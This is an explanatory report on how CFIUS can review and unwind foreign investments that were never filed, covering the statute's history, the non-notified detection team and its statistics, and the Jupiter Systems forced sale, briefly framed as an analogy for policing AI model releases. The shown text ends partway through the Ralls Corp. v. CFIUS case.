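# CFIUS review of completed deals that were never filed, and whether AI releases could be policed the same way

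## What is CFIUS, and why can it reopen a deal that has closed?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government departments, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. A 1975 executive order created it. Its legal powers come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress added in 1988 and has amended several times since. Most foreign buyers do not have to notify CFIUS of a purchase. If they do not, however, CFIUS can open a review years after the deal has closed, and the President can then order the buyer to sell.

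A deal can go ahead unexamined while the government keeps the power to undo it. Governments now have to decide how to police the release of AI models, and they could copy this arrangement by letting developers release first and face review afterwards. Or they could impose a pre-release hold, a period in which a developer may not release a model while a government examines it. CFIUS has no authority over model releases as such, so the comparison is about how to design a regulator, not what current law allows. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that some releases can't be undone.

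### Who sits on it, and what it may review

CFIUS lists nine full members on its website: the heads of the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members, and five White House offices observe. The intelligence director analyzes the threat a deal poses and has no other policy role. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or farm technology. That seat is less secure than the others because it depends on a rider to an annual spending law, as the House Committee on Financial Services noted in *Agricultural Risk Review Act of 2025* (2025), its report on a bill to make the seat permanent.

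The Committee can act only on a "covered transaction", a term defined in Section 721. The oldest category is the control deal, which is a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters" at the company, whether or not the owner ever uses it. The definition of control sets no minimum percentage of shares, so a minority stake can qualify.

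CFIUS can also review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control. The business must work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data of US citizens. The investor must also gain something more than a financial return, such as access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a say in how the company handles the technology or data. CFIUS can't review a foreign fund's purchase of five percent of a chip designer if the fund gets none of those things. It can review real estate deals within a port or close to a military installation or another sensitive government site, though single homes and most urban land are exempt. Congress also gave it authority over later changes in an investor's rights and any arrangement designed to evade review.

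### What CFIUS can do, and what only the President can do

Once CFIUS accepts a full filing, it has 45 days for a review and, if needed, another 45 for an investigation, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. (A government shutdown stops the clock. Funding lapses that affected cases from 2025 stopped it for more than 120 days in total, according to the CFIUS annual report to Congress for that year.) The Committee can clear the deal, or it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that lets the deal stand while reducing its security risk. It cannot permanently forbid the deal, so if it thinks no conditions would be enough, it refers the case to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision.

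The President may "suspend or prohibit" a covered transaction after finding that credible evidence shows a threat to national security and that no other law, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gives adequate protection. If the deal has already closed, prohibiting it means the foreign buyer must divest, by selling or transferring everything it acquired. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a Chinese group to divest Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment it had bought in 2020.

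Very few cases get that far. Of the covered deals that parties filed in full between 2022 and 2024, CFIUS cleared 82 percent without conditions and 13 percent with them, according to its *Filing Guidance*. The parties abandoned about 5 percent, and 0.3 percent reached the President. These figures exclude deals that never came before the Committee. The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that anyone filed, so the public record is mostly annual totals, plus the few cases that ended in a presidential order or that the companies disclosed.

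### Filing is mostly voluntary

Parties can file either a notice or a declaration. A notice is the long form, with extensive exhibits and a fee that depends on the value of the deal. A declaration is the short form, which generally runs to no more than five pages and has no fee. CFIUS responds to a declaration within 30 days, and may clear the deal or request a full notice.

Filing is mandatory for a minority of deals. Parties must file when a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer and the buyer takes a substantial interest in a US business that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They must also file for certain other deals involving critical technologies. CFIUS can penalise a party that fails to file. In 2025, CFIUS assessed 140 declarations, of which 51 were mandatory, and accepted 207 notices of covered transactions. The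 51 is an undercount of mandatory filings because parties may file a notice instead of a declaration.

Everyone else chooses. What a buyer gives up by not filing depends on two adjacent paragraphs of Section 721.

### The wording on unfiled deals and on cleared ones

The first of these paragraphs, subsection (b)(1)(D), is headed "Unilateral initiation of review". In the U.S. Code's wording, "the President or the Committee may initiate a review" of "any covered transaction (other than a covered transaction described in subparagraph (E))". Subparagraph (E) is the safe harbor, which protects most deals from a new review once the government has cleared them. A non-notified transaction, one that may be covered but that the parties never submitted, does not have this protection, so it remains open to review. Section 721 sets no deadline for starting a review, although it does set one for finishing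 it.

In *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, describes completed deals that were never filed with CFIUS as open to review "indefinitely". The law firm HSF Kramer tells its clients that the power to call in a deal "never expires".

The Treasury's regulations set no general deadline for reviewing a closed deal, but they restrict who can start a review after three years. For the first three years after closing, any member of the Committee, or a designee at Under Secretary level or above, can file the "agency notice" that starts a review. After that, only the Chairperson, who is the Treasury Secretary, can file one, in consultation with the other members, according to the copy of the regulation at FindLaw. The regulation sets a deadline only for a small group of investors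 who held "excepted" status, which is reserved for certain investors with close ties to allied countries, and then lost it. CFIUS normally has one year from closing to call in such an investment, and never more than three.

The Committee may not often need its formal power to start a review. Under the same regulation, Treasury staff can ask the parties for information and then ask them to file, and it is hard to refuse when CFIUS can start the review anyway. The Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems filed in 2024 after CFIUS asked. According to the annual report for 2025, none of the 925 declarations since 2018 led to a unilateral review, but this is weak evidence about parties who never came forward.

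The safe harbor applies only after a specific act by the government. Subparagraph (E) covers deals where the Committee has told the parties in writing that it "has completed all action under this section with respect to the transaction", or where the President "has announced a decision not to exercise the President's authority". *Finality of actions under section 721*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, adds a third case, where CFIUS has answered in writing that a filed deal is not a covered transaction.

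Filing alone does not give a deal this safe harbor. CFIUS may respond to a declaration, which is a short form, by telling the parties that it cannot conclude action on that basis. HSF Kramer calls this the CFIUS "shrug". Eleven declarations ended that way in 2025, and those deals had no safe harbor unless the parties then filed a full notice and CFIUS cleared it.

A cleared deal can come back on two grounds:

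- A party gave CFIUS false or misleading material information, or left material information out, documents included.
- A party, or the company that came out of the deal, materially breached a mitigation agreement. The agency that monitors the agreement must certify the breach, and the Committee must find that no other remedy is adequate.

Both grounds concern what the parties did, so an honestly filed deal stays cleared even if the buyer's home government turns hostile or the technology proves far more important than anyone thought. But the protection covers only that deal. If the investor later obtains new rights that amount to control, that change can be a separate covered transaction.

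Suppose that in June 2021 a foreign lens maker buys a small Ohio firm that makes warehouse cameras. No foreign government has a stake in the buyer and the cameras are not a critical technology, so nobody has to file. The parties send a notice anyway, pay the fee and wait up to 90 days. CFIUS then tells them by letter that it has concluded all action. Five years later the Ohio firm wins a contract to put its cameras on the fences of military bases. CFIUS may now strongly object to the foreign ownership, but it cannot reopen the purchase if the parties filed honestly and have kept to any conditions.

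Suppose instead that they save the fee and the three months, and close without filing. When the fence contract attracts attention in 2026, the Treasury Secretary can open a review of the five-year-old purchase, and the President can order the lens maker to sell. The buyer, the cameras and the danger are identical in both versions. The difference is who bears the risk that circumstances change after closing: the government if the parties filed and got their letter, the buyer if they did not. (Whether this threat persuades many buyers to file is a separate and harder question.)

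### How the power developed

The U.S. Code (2006) preserves the 1988 statute as it stood before the larger reforms. The statute let the President or a designee investigate foreign takeovers "proposed or pending on or after" 23 August 1988, the day of enactment. The President could suspend or prohibit them, and could have the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief, including divestment relief" in court. In October 1988, President Reagan delegated the power to the Treasury Secretary, with an instruction to consult CFIUS. The statute had no clause on unilateral review or safe harbor.

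Congress did not mention unfiled deals in that text. But it did not make the President's power depend on a filing either, and divestment would have been little use as a remedy if the power ended at closing. At least some practitioners read the statute this way. Mojuyé (2007) explained in *Foreign Acquisitions of US Companies* that CFIUS could "set aside completed transactions that were not submitted for prior approval". He was writing in April 2007, before Congress had expressly stated any such power.

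In 2006 Dubai Ports World tried to acquire commercial operations at six US ports. The dispute brought intense scrutiny to CFIUS, which had often worked "in relative obscurity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). Amendments in 2007 added the clause on unilateral review, which, in the U.S. Code (2014), applies to "any covered transaction". They also let the Committee reopen a deal it had already examined if a party had supplied false information or omitted something material. For unfiled deals, the amendments seem mostly to have confirmed a power the government already claimed.

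The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) extended the Committee's reach to non-controlling investments and real estate, which enlarged the pool of deals that could go unfiled. It created the declaration and, with it, the first mandatory filings. It also wrote the exception for cleared deals into the unilateral-review clause, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Buyers already had similar protection, but under a regulation that the Treasury could have rewritten, an earlier version of *Finality of actions under section 721* in the Code of Federal Regulations. CFIUS could already review covered deals that nobody had filed, and FIRRMA required it to "establish a process to identify" them.

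### Why "retroactive" is a loose word for this

Section 721 is rarely retroactive in the strict sense, though people use that word when a government undoes a five-year-old purchase. A retroactive law attaches new consequences to something people did before the law existed. When the Chinese group bought Jupiter Systems in 2020, the President had already had the power to undo such purchases for 32 years, and only the review came late.

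The rules mostly avoid applying retroactively. Under the finality rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, no divestment is available for deals that closed before 23 August 1988. Non-controlling investments are open to review only if they were made after the 2018 reform, FIRRMA, or its pilot programme covered them, so CFIUS cannot review a small stake and board seat that a foreign investor took in 2015 unless the investor's rights change. FIRRMA also made any material breach of a mitigation agreement a possible ground for reopening a deal, but if the original review began before 13 August 2018, the breach must still be intentional. The rules come closest to true retroactivity in their treatment of takeovers that had been agreed but not closed when the 1988 statute took effect.

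A government that passed a law next year and used it against AI models already on the market would be applying the law retroactively. CFIUS does not do this, so the government could not cite Section 721 as a precedent.

The statute, Section 721, is old, but the government's view of what threatens national security keeps changing, and CFIUS applies the view it holds on the day of the review. In September 2022, for instance, an executive order gave the Committee new direction on risks to consider. A buyer who closed in 2019 without filing could not have known about that order, even after reading all of Section 721.

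## How does CFIUS find deals that nobody filed?

FIRRMA requires CFIUS to look for unfiled deals, and a team at the Treasury now leads the search. Each year CFIUS publishes how many of these deals it looked into and how many of them led to a filing. It does not publish an estimate of how many it missed, the figure that anyone thinking of copying the system would most want.

### The team and its sources

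Lawyers tend to call this group the non-notified team. CFIUS has had additional resources for the work since FIRRMA, according to Steptoe's *Key Takeaways From the 2022 CFIUS Annual Report*. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote in Mondaq's *CFIUS 2021 Annual Report* that CFIUS had "hired dozens of staff" to monitor and investigate unfiled deals. In its annual reports for 2022 to 2025, CFIUS gives no headcount or budget for the team in the passages on unfiled deals and on hiring.

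Section 721 requires CFIUS to tell Congress each year how it might find more unfiled deals and what resources that would take. For 2025, CFIUS mentioned additional staff, new tools and datasets, and regular coordination among its member agencies, but it didn't say how much any of these would cost.

CFIUS named seven sources of leads for 2025: referrals from other agencies, tips from the public, classified reporting, the media, self-disclosures by companies, notifications from Congress and commercial databases. Its list for 2022 had only five of these. Classified reporting and self-disclosures first appear in the list for 2023, though CFIUS may have used them earlier without saying so.

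Several of these sources depend on someone outside the team noticing a deal and reporting it. The Treasury runs a mailbox for public tips, and in its report for 2021 CFIUS suggested that it would find more deals if more people knew about the mailbox. The Committee learned from a public tip that a Chinese-owned company had bought land near a missile base in Wyoming, and in 2024 the President ordered the purchase undone.

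The team can also search for unfiled deals itself in commercial databases. CFIUS doesn't name the ones the team uses, but it describes two that it used for a separate annual study of investors from countries that boycott Israel or do not ban terrorist organizations. It used Refinitiv for 2024 and PitchBook for 2025. Both databases list each deal's date, the home countries of the buyer and target, the target's sector and, for most deals, the price and the size of the stake.

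That is enough to spot a foreign takeover of an American chip designer. It is much less useful for a small investment, because CFIUS's authority may depend on board seats and access rights, which are not among the fields it describes. A database may also have no record of a private deal that the parties never announced. Unannounced minority investments are therefore probably the hardest deals to find, although CFIUS publishes nothing that would confirm this.

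The same study does suggest that the team can be thorough about deals it knows of. In 2025 CFIUS identified 13 acquisitions by investors from Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and it says that every one went through either a formal review or the procedures for unfiled deals. This group is small and leaves out any deal that CFIUS's sources missed.

### From thousands of deals to a handful of filings

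The team first screens for unfiled deals. In 2025 CFIUS identified "thousands of potential non-notified transactions" and investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry. The Treasury opened 62 inquiries. CFIUS then requested a filing for nine deals, and in two more cases the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally requested a filing.

CFIUS applies a stricter test as a case progresses. It contacts the parties if it believes that a deal may be covered and may raise national security considerations. It asks for a filing only if it concludes, after considering the parties' answers, that the deal is covered and may raise such considerations.

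The Ohio camera firm from the previous section shows how this might work if the lens maker never filed. Someone screening deals in 2021 would have seen a small supplier of warehouse equipment and probably moved on. After the firm wins its military contract in 2026, a defense official refers the old purchase to the Treasury. The team looks into who owns the lens maker and what the cameras can do. It opens an inquiry and writes to the parties, perhaps to ask who can see the footage. If the answers are worrying, CFIUS asks for a filing, and the case then follows the ordinary timetable.

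A deal does not gain safe harbor when the team stops looking into it, so the lens maker could have answered every question in 2022, heard nothing more, and still faced a review in 2026. By the time an inquiry comes after closing, the seller has usually been paid, and Squire Patton Boggs warned in *CFIUS Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2024 Released* (2025) that the risk then shifts, "often entirely", to the investor.

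CFIUS's yearly counts suggest that most of its inquiries end without a filing. In 2025, for example, 62 inquiries led to only 11 filings. CFIUS states that in "most instances" where it has asked for more information, the parties respond by filing a notice, but it used the same sentence for 2020 and 2021, so this is probably old wording that nobody has updated.

### What the team can demand from the parties

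Until late 2024, the regulations let Treasury staff ask the parties to an unfiled deal for the information needed to decide whether the deal was covered, such as who the buyer was and what rights it had acquired. Staff had a much weaker basis for asking whether the deal was dangerous, which is usually harder to determine.

The Treasury changed this with a rule issued in November 2024, which took effect the following month. Staff can now also require information on whether an unfiled deal may raise national security considerations and whether the parties were legally required to file it. In the Ohio case, they could ask about the firm's customers and the security of its footage before anyone filed. The rule also widened the Committee's use of subpoenas, including to people who were not parties to the deal. A former employee or a supplier, for example, might have information that the buyer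 would not volunteer.

The same rule made false answers more expensive. It raised the maximum penalty for a material misstatement or omission from $250,000 to $5 million per violation. It also extended the penalty to statements made outside a formal review, which matters here because an inquiry into an unfiled deal takes place before any review exists. (Penalties for failing to make a mandatory filing are a separate matter.)

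It is too early to judge how much difference this makes. In 2024 CFIUS assessed one penalty for material misstatements, but the misstatements were in a notice and its supporting information, so the parties had already filed. CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Inquiries also led to fewer filings in 2025, the first full year under the new rule, but this is weak evidence against the rule, because better answers could just as easily persuade the team to drop a case as to pursue it.

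### The figures by year

CFIUS first published figures on unfiled deals in its report for 2020, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2020 Annual Report* (2021), so the series covers only six years. The percentages below are calculated from the counts.

| Year | Investigated | Put forward (2020–22) or inquiry opened (2023–25) | Filing requested | Filed after contact, before a request | Requests as share of deals put forward or inquiries |
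|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 117 | 17 | not given | 15% |
| 2021 | not given | 135 | 8 | not given | 6% |
| 2022 | not given | 84 | 11, plus 8 for deals identified earlier | not given | 13%, without the 8 |
| 2023 | not given | 60 | 13 | 3 | 22% |
| 2024 | 98 | 76 | 12 | 5 | 16% |
| 2025 | 90 | 62 | 9 | 2 | 15% |

For 2020 to 2022, CFIUS reported the number of deals "put forward to the Committee for consideration", but since 2023 it has reported the number of inquiries that the Treasury opened. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) treats the 84 deals of 2022 as inquiries and compares them directly with later years. That may be right, but CFIUS has not confirmed that the two counts measure the same thing, so the drop from 84 to 60 may not reflect a real decline.

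Counts for every stage after screening are available only for 2024 and 2025. CFIUS opened an official inquiry into 78 percent of the deals it investigated in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. Filings, requested or volunteered, came to 22 percent of inquiries in 2024 and 18 percent in 2025. Overall, about one in six investigated deals led to a filing in 2024, and about one in eight in 2025.

Most deals drop out at screening, where the figures are vaguest. "Thousands" must mean at least 2,000, so fewer than 5 percent of the deals on the initial list were investigated in each year. If the true number was 6,000, the share was under 2 percent. Squire Patton Boggs infers from this that many deals probably don't warrant a filing. That seems likely, but the team's decision to pass over a deal doesn't prove the deal was harmless.

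The yearly shares also mix deals from different years, because CFIUS can request a filing long after it first identifies a deal. CFIUS reported how many requests concerned deals from earlier years only for 2022, when eight of 19 did. If all eight concerned deals identified in 2021, the share of that year's deals that led to a request would double from 6 to 12 percent. Sidley's *Top 10 Takeaways From Treasury's CY 2021 CFIUS Annual Report* (2022) noted that the share had fallen from 15 to 6 percent while the number of identified deals rose, and said that an inquiry "is not necessarily a cause for panic". Pooling the years avoids most of this problem. From 2020 to 2025, CFIUS put forward or opened inquiries into 534 deals and made 78 requests, or roughly one for every seven deals.

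### Why did the numbers fall in 2025?

Every count in the table fell between 2024 and 2025, with larger percentage drops at the later stages. Investigations fell by 8 percent, inquiries by 18 percent, and filings of both kinds combined by 35 percent, from 17 to 11.

The government shutdown in late 2025 is an obvious possible cause of the drop. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026) puts the disruption at about a month and a half, or an eighth of the year. (The 120 days of stopped clocks in the previous section cover three funding lapses, and some of those days probably fell in 2026.) Losing an eighth of the year would have cut inquiries from 76 in 2024 to about 66, which accounts for most of the fall to 62, but it would have cut filings only from 17 to 15. Clifford Chance also notes that the member agencies play a key role in judging whether an unfiled deal raises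 national security considerations. If their absence delayed the later stages most, that would fit the pattern.

The team may also have run out of old cases. Deals from before FIRRMA took up about 80 percent of the work on unfiled deals in 2020, about 26 percent in 2021 and less than one percent in 2022. If the share of work roughly matched the share of deals, about 35 of the 135 deals put forward in 2021 were old, compared with almost none of the 84 in 2022. That would explain about two-thirds of the drop between those years. It cannot explain a fall in 2025, because the pre-FIRRMA backlog had been gone for three years. CFIUS said more broadly in its 2022 report that it was working through deals that predate its current level of resources, which could include some from 2019 or 2020. But if the team had been running out of those deals too, inquiries should not have risen in 2024.

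The team may also have put less effort into finding unfiled deals. Wiley describes a "less strident enforcement posture" in 2025, citing the absence of disclosed penalties and a fall in compliance visits from 79 to 40. But those visits check whether companies are keeping to their mitigation agreements, which is separate from finding unfiled deals. The 79 visits in 2024 were also unusually high, since CFIUS reported 44 in 2022 and 43 in 2023. CFIUS did admit to "considerable staffing shortages" at its member agencies during the funding lapses, but the effect of those shortages is hard to separate from that of the shutdown itself.

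Clifford Chance suggests a more favorable explanation, that CFIUS is becoming more selective about the deals it pursues. But in that case a larger share of inquiries should have led to filings, and the share fell. Parties may also have left fewer worrying deals unfiled for CFIUS to find, since total filings rose from 325 to 347 in 2025.

The fall from 76 inquiries in 2024 to 62 in 2025 may be partly chance. If inquiries arose at random at the same underlying rate in both years, a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time. The 2025 figure is also slightly above the 60 inquiries of 2023. The shutdown probably accounts for part of the decline, but two years of figures are too few to show a lasting change in how hard CFIUS looks for unfiled deals.

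### How many deals does it miss?

Nobody outside the government knows CFIUS's detection rate, the share of risky unfiled deals that it finds, and it isn't clear that anyone inside does either. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many such deals existed, and CFIUS publishes nothing about that. If it found 11 risky deals in a year, its published figures would be the same whether it had missed one and caught 92 percent of them or missed 99 and caught 10 percent.

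The number of filings CFIUS requests is an uncertain measure of how many unfiled deals posed a risk, because a request means only that a deal may raise national security considerations, and the review may find nothing wrong. CFIUS does not report how many of the requested filings ended in clearance, mitigation or a forced sale. It wrote in its reports for 2022 and 2023 that such cases "often require mitigation measures", but left this out of its reports for 2024 and 2025.

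So a rise or fall in the figures is hard to interpret. More inquiries could mean that the team has become better at searching or that more buyers are avoiding review. The few known cases provide little further evidence. The Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems bought the company in 2020, when the team looked into at least 117 other deals, and did not file until 2024. The team can evidently still catch a deal after several years, but this one case doesn't show how many similar purchases remain undiscovered.

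CFIUS could estimate what it misses in two ways. It could fully investigate a random sample of the deals it screened out, which would show how often screening goes wrong, but not how many deals never came to its attention. It could also compare its sources. Suppose databases turned up 40 deals that deserved a filing and tips turned up 20, with 10 deals on both lists. The databases would have included half of the deals found through tips. If they also included half of all the deals that deserved a filing, there were about 80, of which the two sources found 50. This estimate would probably be too low, because a buyer who works to hide a deal is likely to keep it off both lists. Outsiders can't make the estimate from CFIUS's annual reports, which name the sources but don't give the number of deals from each or the overlap.

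## How is a completed deal forced apart?

CFIUS works in private, so outsiders rarely see how it makes a buyer give up a company. The Jupiter Systems case is an exception because it went to court. Jupiter, in Hayward, California, makes the processors behind large video walls in military command centers. Suirui Group, a Beijing company that sells videoconferencing software, bought it in 2020 without telling CFIUS. Suirui missed the President's deadline to sell, and the Department of Justice sued in February 2026, the first time it had gone to court to enforce a presidential order under Section 721. The filings cover nearly every step, though much of the account comes from the government.

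### From closing to the first email

Suirui closed its purchase of Jupiter on 28 February 2020. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reported in June 2026 that Suirui paid $7.5 million to a subsidiary of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The magazine examined more than 500 pages of records for the article. Jupiter has about 30 employees, but it has sold to every branch of the US military, and the Army uses its software in 40 systems. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that Suirui thought the deal was too small to need reporting, given what CFIUS compliance might cost.

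CFIUS first wrote to Jupiter on 27 March 2024, four years and one month after the deal closed. The emails bounced because officials had addressed them to Sidney Rittenberg Jr., a chief executive who had already resigned. CFIUS reached his successor, Jay Xia, the next day. That month it also asked the companies to file a notice, one of 12 such requests it made in 2024.

More than three years had passed since closing, so only the Treasury Secretary could have opened a review without a filing from the companies. CFIUS asked the companies to file, and they did so in October. Officials had sent Jupiter more than a dozen sets of questions about its customers, technology and staff, and the companies "routinely requested extensions", according to court documents cited by The Wire China. The statutory deadlines start running only when CFIUS accepts a notice or opens a review itself, so the seven months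 between the request and the filing did not count toward them.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before CFIUS imposes conditions or sends a case to the President, it must assess the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security. Under its regulations, the threat is the foreign buyer's intent and ability to do harm. A vulnerability is something about the American business that leaves it open to harm, and the consequence is the damage that could follow if the buyer exploited it. A deal may raise little concern if the business offers little to exploit, as when a hostile state buys a chain of bakeries, or if the buyer poses little threat, as when a friendly one buys a radar maker.

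One of the government's main concerns about the threat from Suirui was China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. China Mobile held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint a director. The government also pointed to Chinese laws that require companies to help the state's intelligence agencies. Suirui told CFIUS that, as of 2021, one of its subsidiaries was pursuing "military business" in China.

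The vulnerability was that Jupiter's products were already inside military and critical infrastructure systems, and someone could have planted a weakness in the products' hardware or software. The head of CFIUS told the court that the consequence could be that someone gains unauthorized access to government data or disables critical systems. Jupiter went from two Chinese parts before the purchase to more than 20 by January 2025, but its former head of sales, Justin Shong, told The Wire China that this was because the company had started selling monitors made in China. It still assembled its processors in California. An Air Force system that uses one of them is cut off from the wider internet, which would make remote access harder but would not remove a flaw built into the processor.

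Whether Suirui ever misused its position is unclear. Rittenberg says he refused to hand over Jupiter's software code and sales data, which Suirui's founder, Shu Cheng, wanted. According to Shong, Suirui got access to "our entire system" after Xia took charge in February 2024. Matt Pestana, Jupiter's senior director of operations, told the court that Suirui had followed the company's finances but had not sought to change or access its engineering, software or technical data. None of the three is neutral. Rittenberg left after a feud with Shu, Shong describes himself as loyal to Rittenberg, and Pestana worked for a company that Suirui owned. In court, a lawyer asked Sarah Oldham, a CFIUS official, whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, and she said she could not discuss it without going into classified information.

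CFIUS did not need to settle this, because it assesses what an owner could do. The law firm Freshfields warns clients in *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) that arguing with the Committee about whether a risk exists usually means "shadowboxing with hypotheticals". The firm adds that once CFIUS has found a serious vulnerability in an American company, it can generally make a strong enough case about the threat from a Chinese investor. If that is right, the three-part test does little to protect a Chinese buyer whose target sells to the military.

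### Failed talks and a formal review

On 30 December 2024, CFIUS told Xia that the purchase posed risks to national security. At that stage it proposed a mitigation agreement rather than demanding a sale. Suirui could have stayed on as a passive owner with limited access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. Jupiter would have had to employ only US citizens as top executives, have outside auditors check its cybersecurity, and publicly disclose its foreign ownership.

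Suirui and Jupiter rejected the terms and, after five phone calls in January 2025, stopped talking to CFIUS. The companies later told the court that they had cooperated, but according to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026), they never engaged meaningfully with the proposal. CFIUS may set deadlines for answers to its questions and reject a notice if the parties miss them. It rejected the companies' notice on those grounds that January, and they refused to file again.

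The Committee needed an open review to continue discussing conditions, and there was none because the companies had not filed a notice. The Treasury therefore opened one on its own authority on 7 April 2025, more than a year after the first email and about three months after the companies withdrew from the discussions.

The parties cannot prolong a formal review by refusing to file, and CFIUS can refer the deal to the President at any point during it. President Trump signed his order on 8 July 2025, 92 days after the review began; the normal maximum is 105, including the President's own 15 days. The formal procedure was quite fast. Most of the five years had passed before CFIUS knew about the deal, and the voluntary stage took up most of the rest.

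CFIUS can limit the buyer's access while it decides. Section 721 lets it suspend a deal that has not closed. If the deal has closed, CFIUS can impose temporary conditions that last until the Committee or the President finishes with the case. In its complaint, the Department of Justice mentions no such conditions on Suirui before the President's order. Jupiter began restricting Suirui's access only in the week after the order. If there were no earlier limits, Suirui kept whatever access it had for more than 15 months after CFIUS first made contact.

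During the formal review, CFIUS concluded that conditions were no longer enough and that Suirui would have to give up the company. The complaint does not explain what had changed since December. The companies' behavior is a likely reason. A mitigation agreement lasts for years and depends on the owner's compliance, and Suirui had just missed deadlines and left the talks. CFIUS offered to discuss a voluntary exit and sent terms. Suirui rejected them, so the case went to the President.

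### The President's findings and his order

The two findings the President must make before prohibiting a deal require little proof. For the first, he needs only credible evidence that leads him to believe the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He does not have to find that the buyer has done anything wrong or probably will. The second is that other laws are inadequate, which the statute leaves to "the judgment of the President".

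The President must find other laws inadequate before using Section 721, which is supposed to reserve it for cases that ordinary law cannot handle. For instance, the armed forces could stop buying from Jupiter, but that would do nothing about the processors they already use. It is hard to know how seriously Presidents take the requirement, because no court can review the finding.

The main terms of the order were:

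- Suirui had 120 days to divest all its equity and assets in Jupiter, tangible and intangible, wherever they were. CFIUS could extend the deadline.
- Suirui and its staff had to stop using certain nonpublic information held by Jupiter at once, unless CFIUS approved the access.
- Suirui had to tell CFIUS who the buyer was before any sale, and CFIUS had 30 days to object.
- The companies had to certify every week that they were complying, and certify again once the sale was complete.

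CFIUS could also take whatever measures it thought necessary to verify compliance, and the Attorney General could enforce the order in court.

The right to object to a buyer can be used to stop Suirui from selling Jupiter to a friendly company to keep its influence. The access ban covers the months before a sale, when Suirui still owns Jupiter and knows it has to sell.

Since buying Jupiter in 2020, Suirui had transferred 5.4 percent of Jupiter's shares to its former chief executive and 1.2 percent to a company called Europa Partners, and the order left those transfers in place. It was stricter about Jupiter's Asian subsidiaries. Unless CFIUS approved, Jupiter could not keep an interest in anything they had acquired or created since the purchase. Its Shenzhen subsidiary had no staff in 2020 and 33 by 2023, most of them in hardware research and development, so this part of the order split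 up a business that had grown under Suirui.

### Seven months without a buyer

Jupiter started its access controls within about a week. It cut off access for two people who worked for both companies, Tong Yongbo and Xia. But Xia kept running the search for a buyer and sent the government weekly updates. Officials from the Defense Department and the Treasury met weekly with the companies and visited the Hayward office in August.

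The 120 days ended on 5 November 2025. In September, Suirui asked for 90 more days, and the two departments gave it 60. In early January they extended the deadline again, to 3 February 2026, and said they would consider more time only if Suirui produced a term sheet for a complete sale by 20 January. Suirui missed both dates.

Even 120 days is short for selling a company. In *Suirui International Required to Divest 2020 Acquisition of Jupiter Systems*, from the trade publication AVNetwork, someone working with CFIUS on the sale said that the process normally takes "six or 12 months" and that the CFIUS team had never seen anyone do it in 120 days. With the extensions, Suirui had 210 days, or about seven months, which is at the low end of the normal range.

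Jupiter held sale talks with at least three companies from the United Arab Emirates but reached no deal. According to court filings, an American display company, NanoLumens, proposed to buy Jupiter for less than $10.5 million, and Suirui refused. NanoLumens' chief executive instead describes "limited exploratory discussions" that ended without formal negotiations.

Pestana testified that Suirui didn't think Beijing would approve a sale to an American company. Shu Cheng wrote to US officials in December that he reported to the Chinese authorities after each meeting with the US side, and that his work was "very difficult" because he had to satisfy both governments. He also said that Beijing was giving the case as much attention as the proposed sale of Panama port assets by a Hong Kong conglomerate, which China has refused to approve.

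So a buyer had to be acceptable to two governments with opposing interests, though the order gave only one of them a formal right to object. Suirui gave this as the reason for the delay, and it may well have been true. But the explanation was a poor argument for leaving Suirui in charge, because CFIUS was worried that Suirui would have to do what Beijing wanted, and Suirui was now telling American officials that it could not sell without Beijing's consent.

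Jupiter was also running out of money. At one point Xia told officials that the company had enough cash for two more weeks. In October, Pestana wrote to CFIUS that the Air Force had suspended purchases and had cited the President's order. In December, part of the Defense Department began buying again, for a military installation. The order was meant to protect Jupiter's customers, but it also drove one away, and each lost contract made the company harder to sell.

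### What a court may review

Under Section 721, no court can review the President's decision to prohibit a deal or his finding that the buyer might threaten national security. But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that a buyer can challenge the procedure.

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals with ties to Sany, a Chinese machinery maker. In March 2012, it bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, on sites in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls filed with CFIUS only in June, after closing. CFIUS ordered it to stop construction and stay off the sites during the review. In September, President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to divest. The government had never shown Ralls the evidence behind these orders.

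Ralls sued, and the trial court dismissed the case. The D.C. Circuit reversed. It agreed that courts cannot review the President's judgment about a threat, but held that the ban on review did not bar a claim about how the government had reached its decision. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and Ralls had owned the wind farm companies from the day the deal closed. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up any protection by not filing first.

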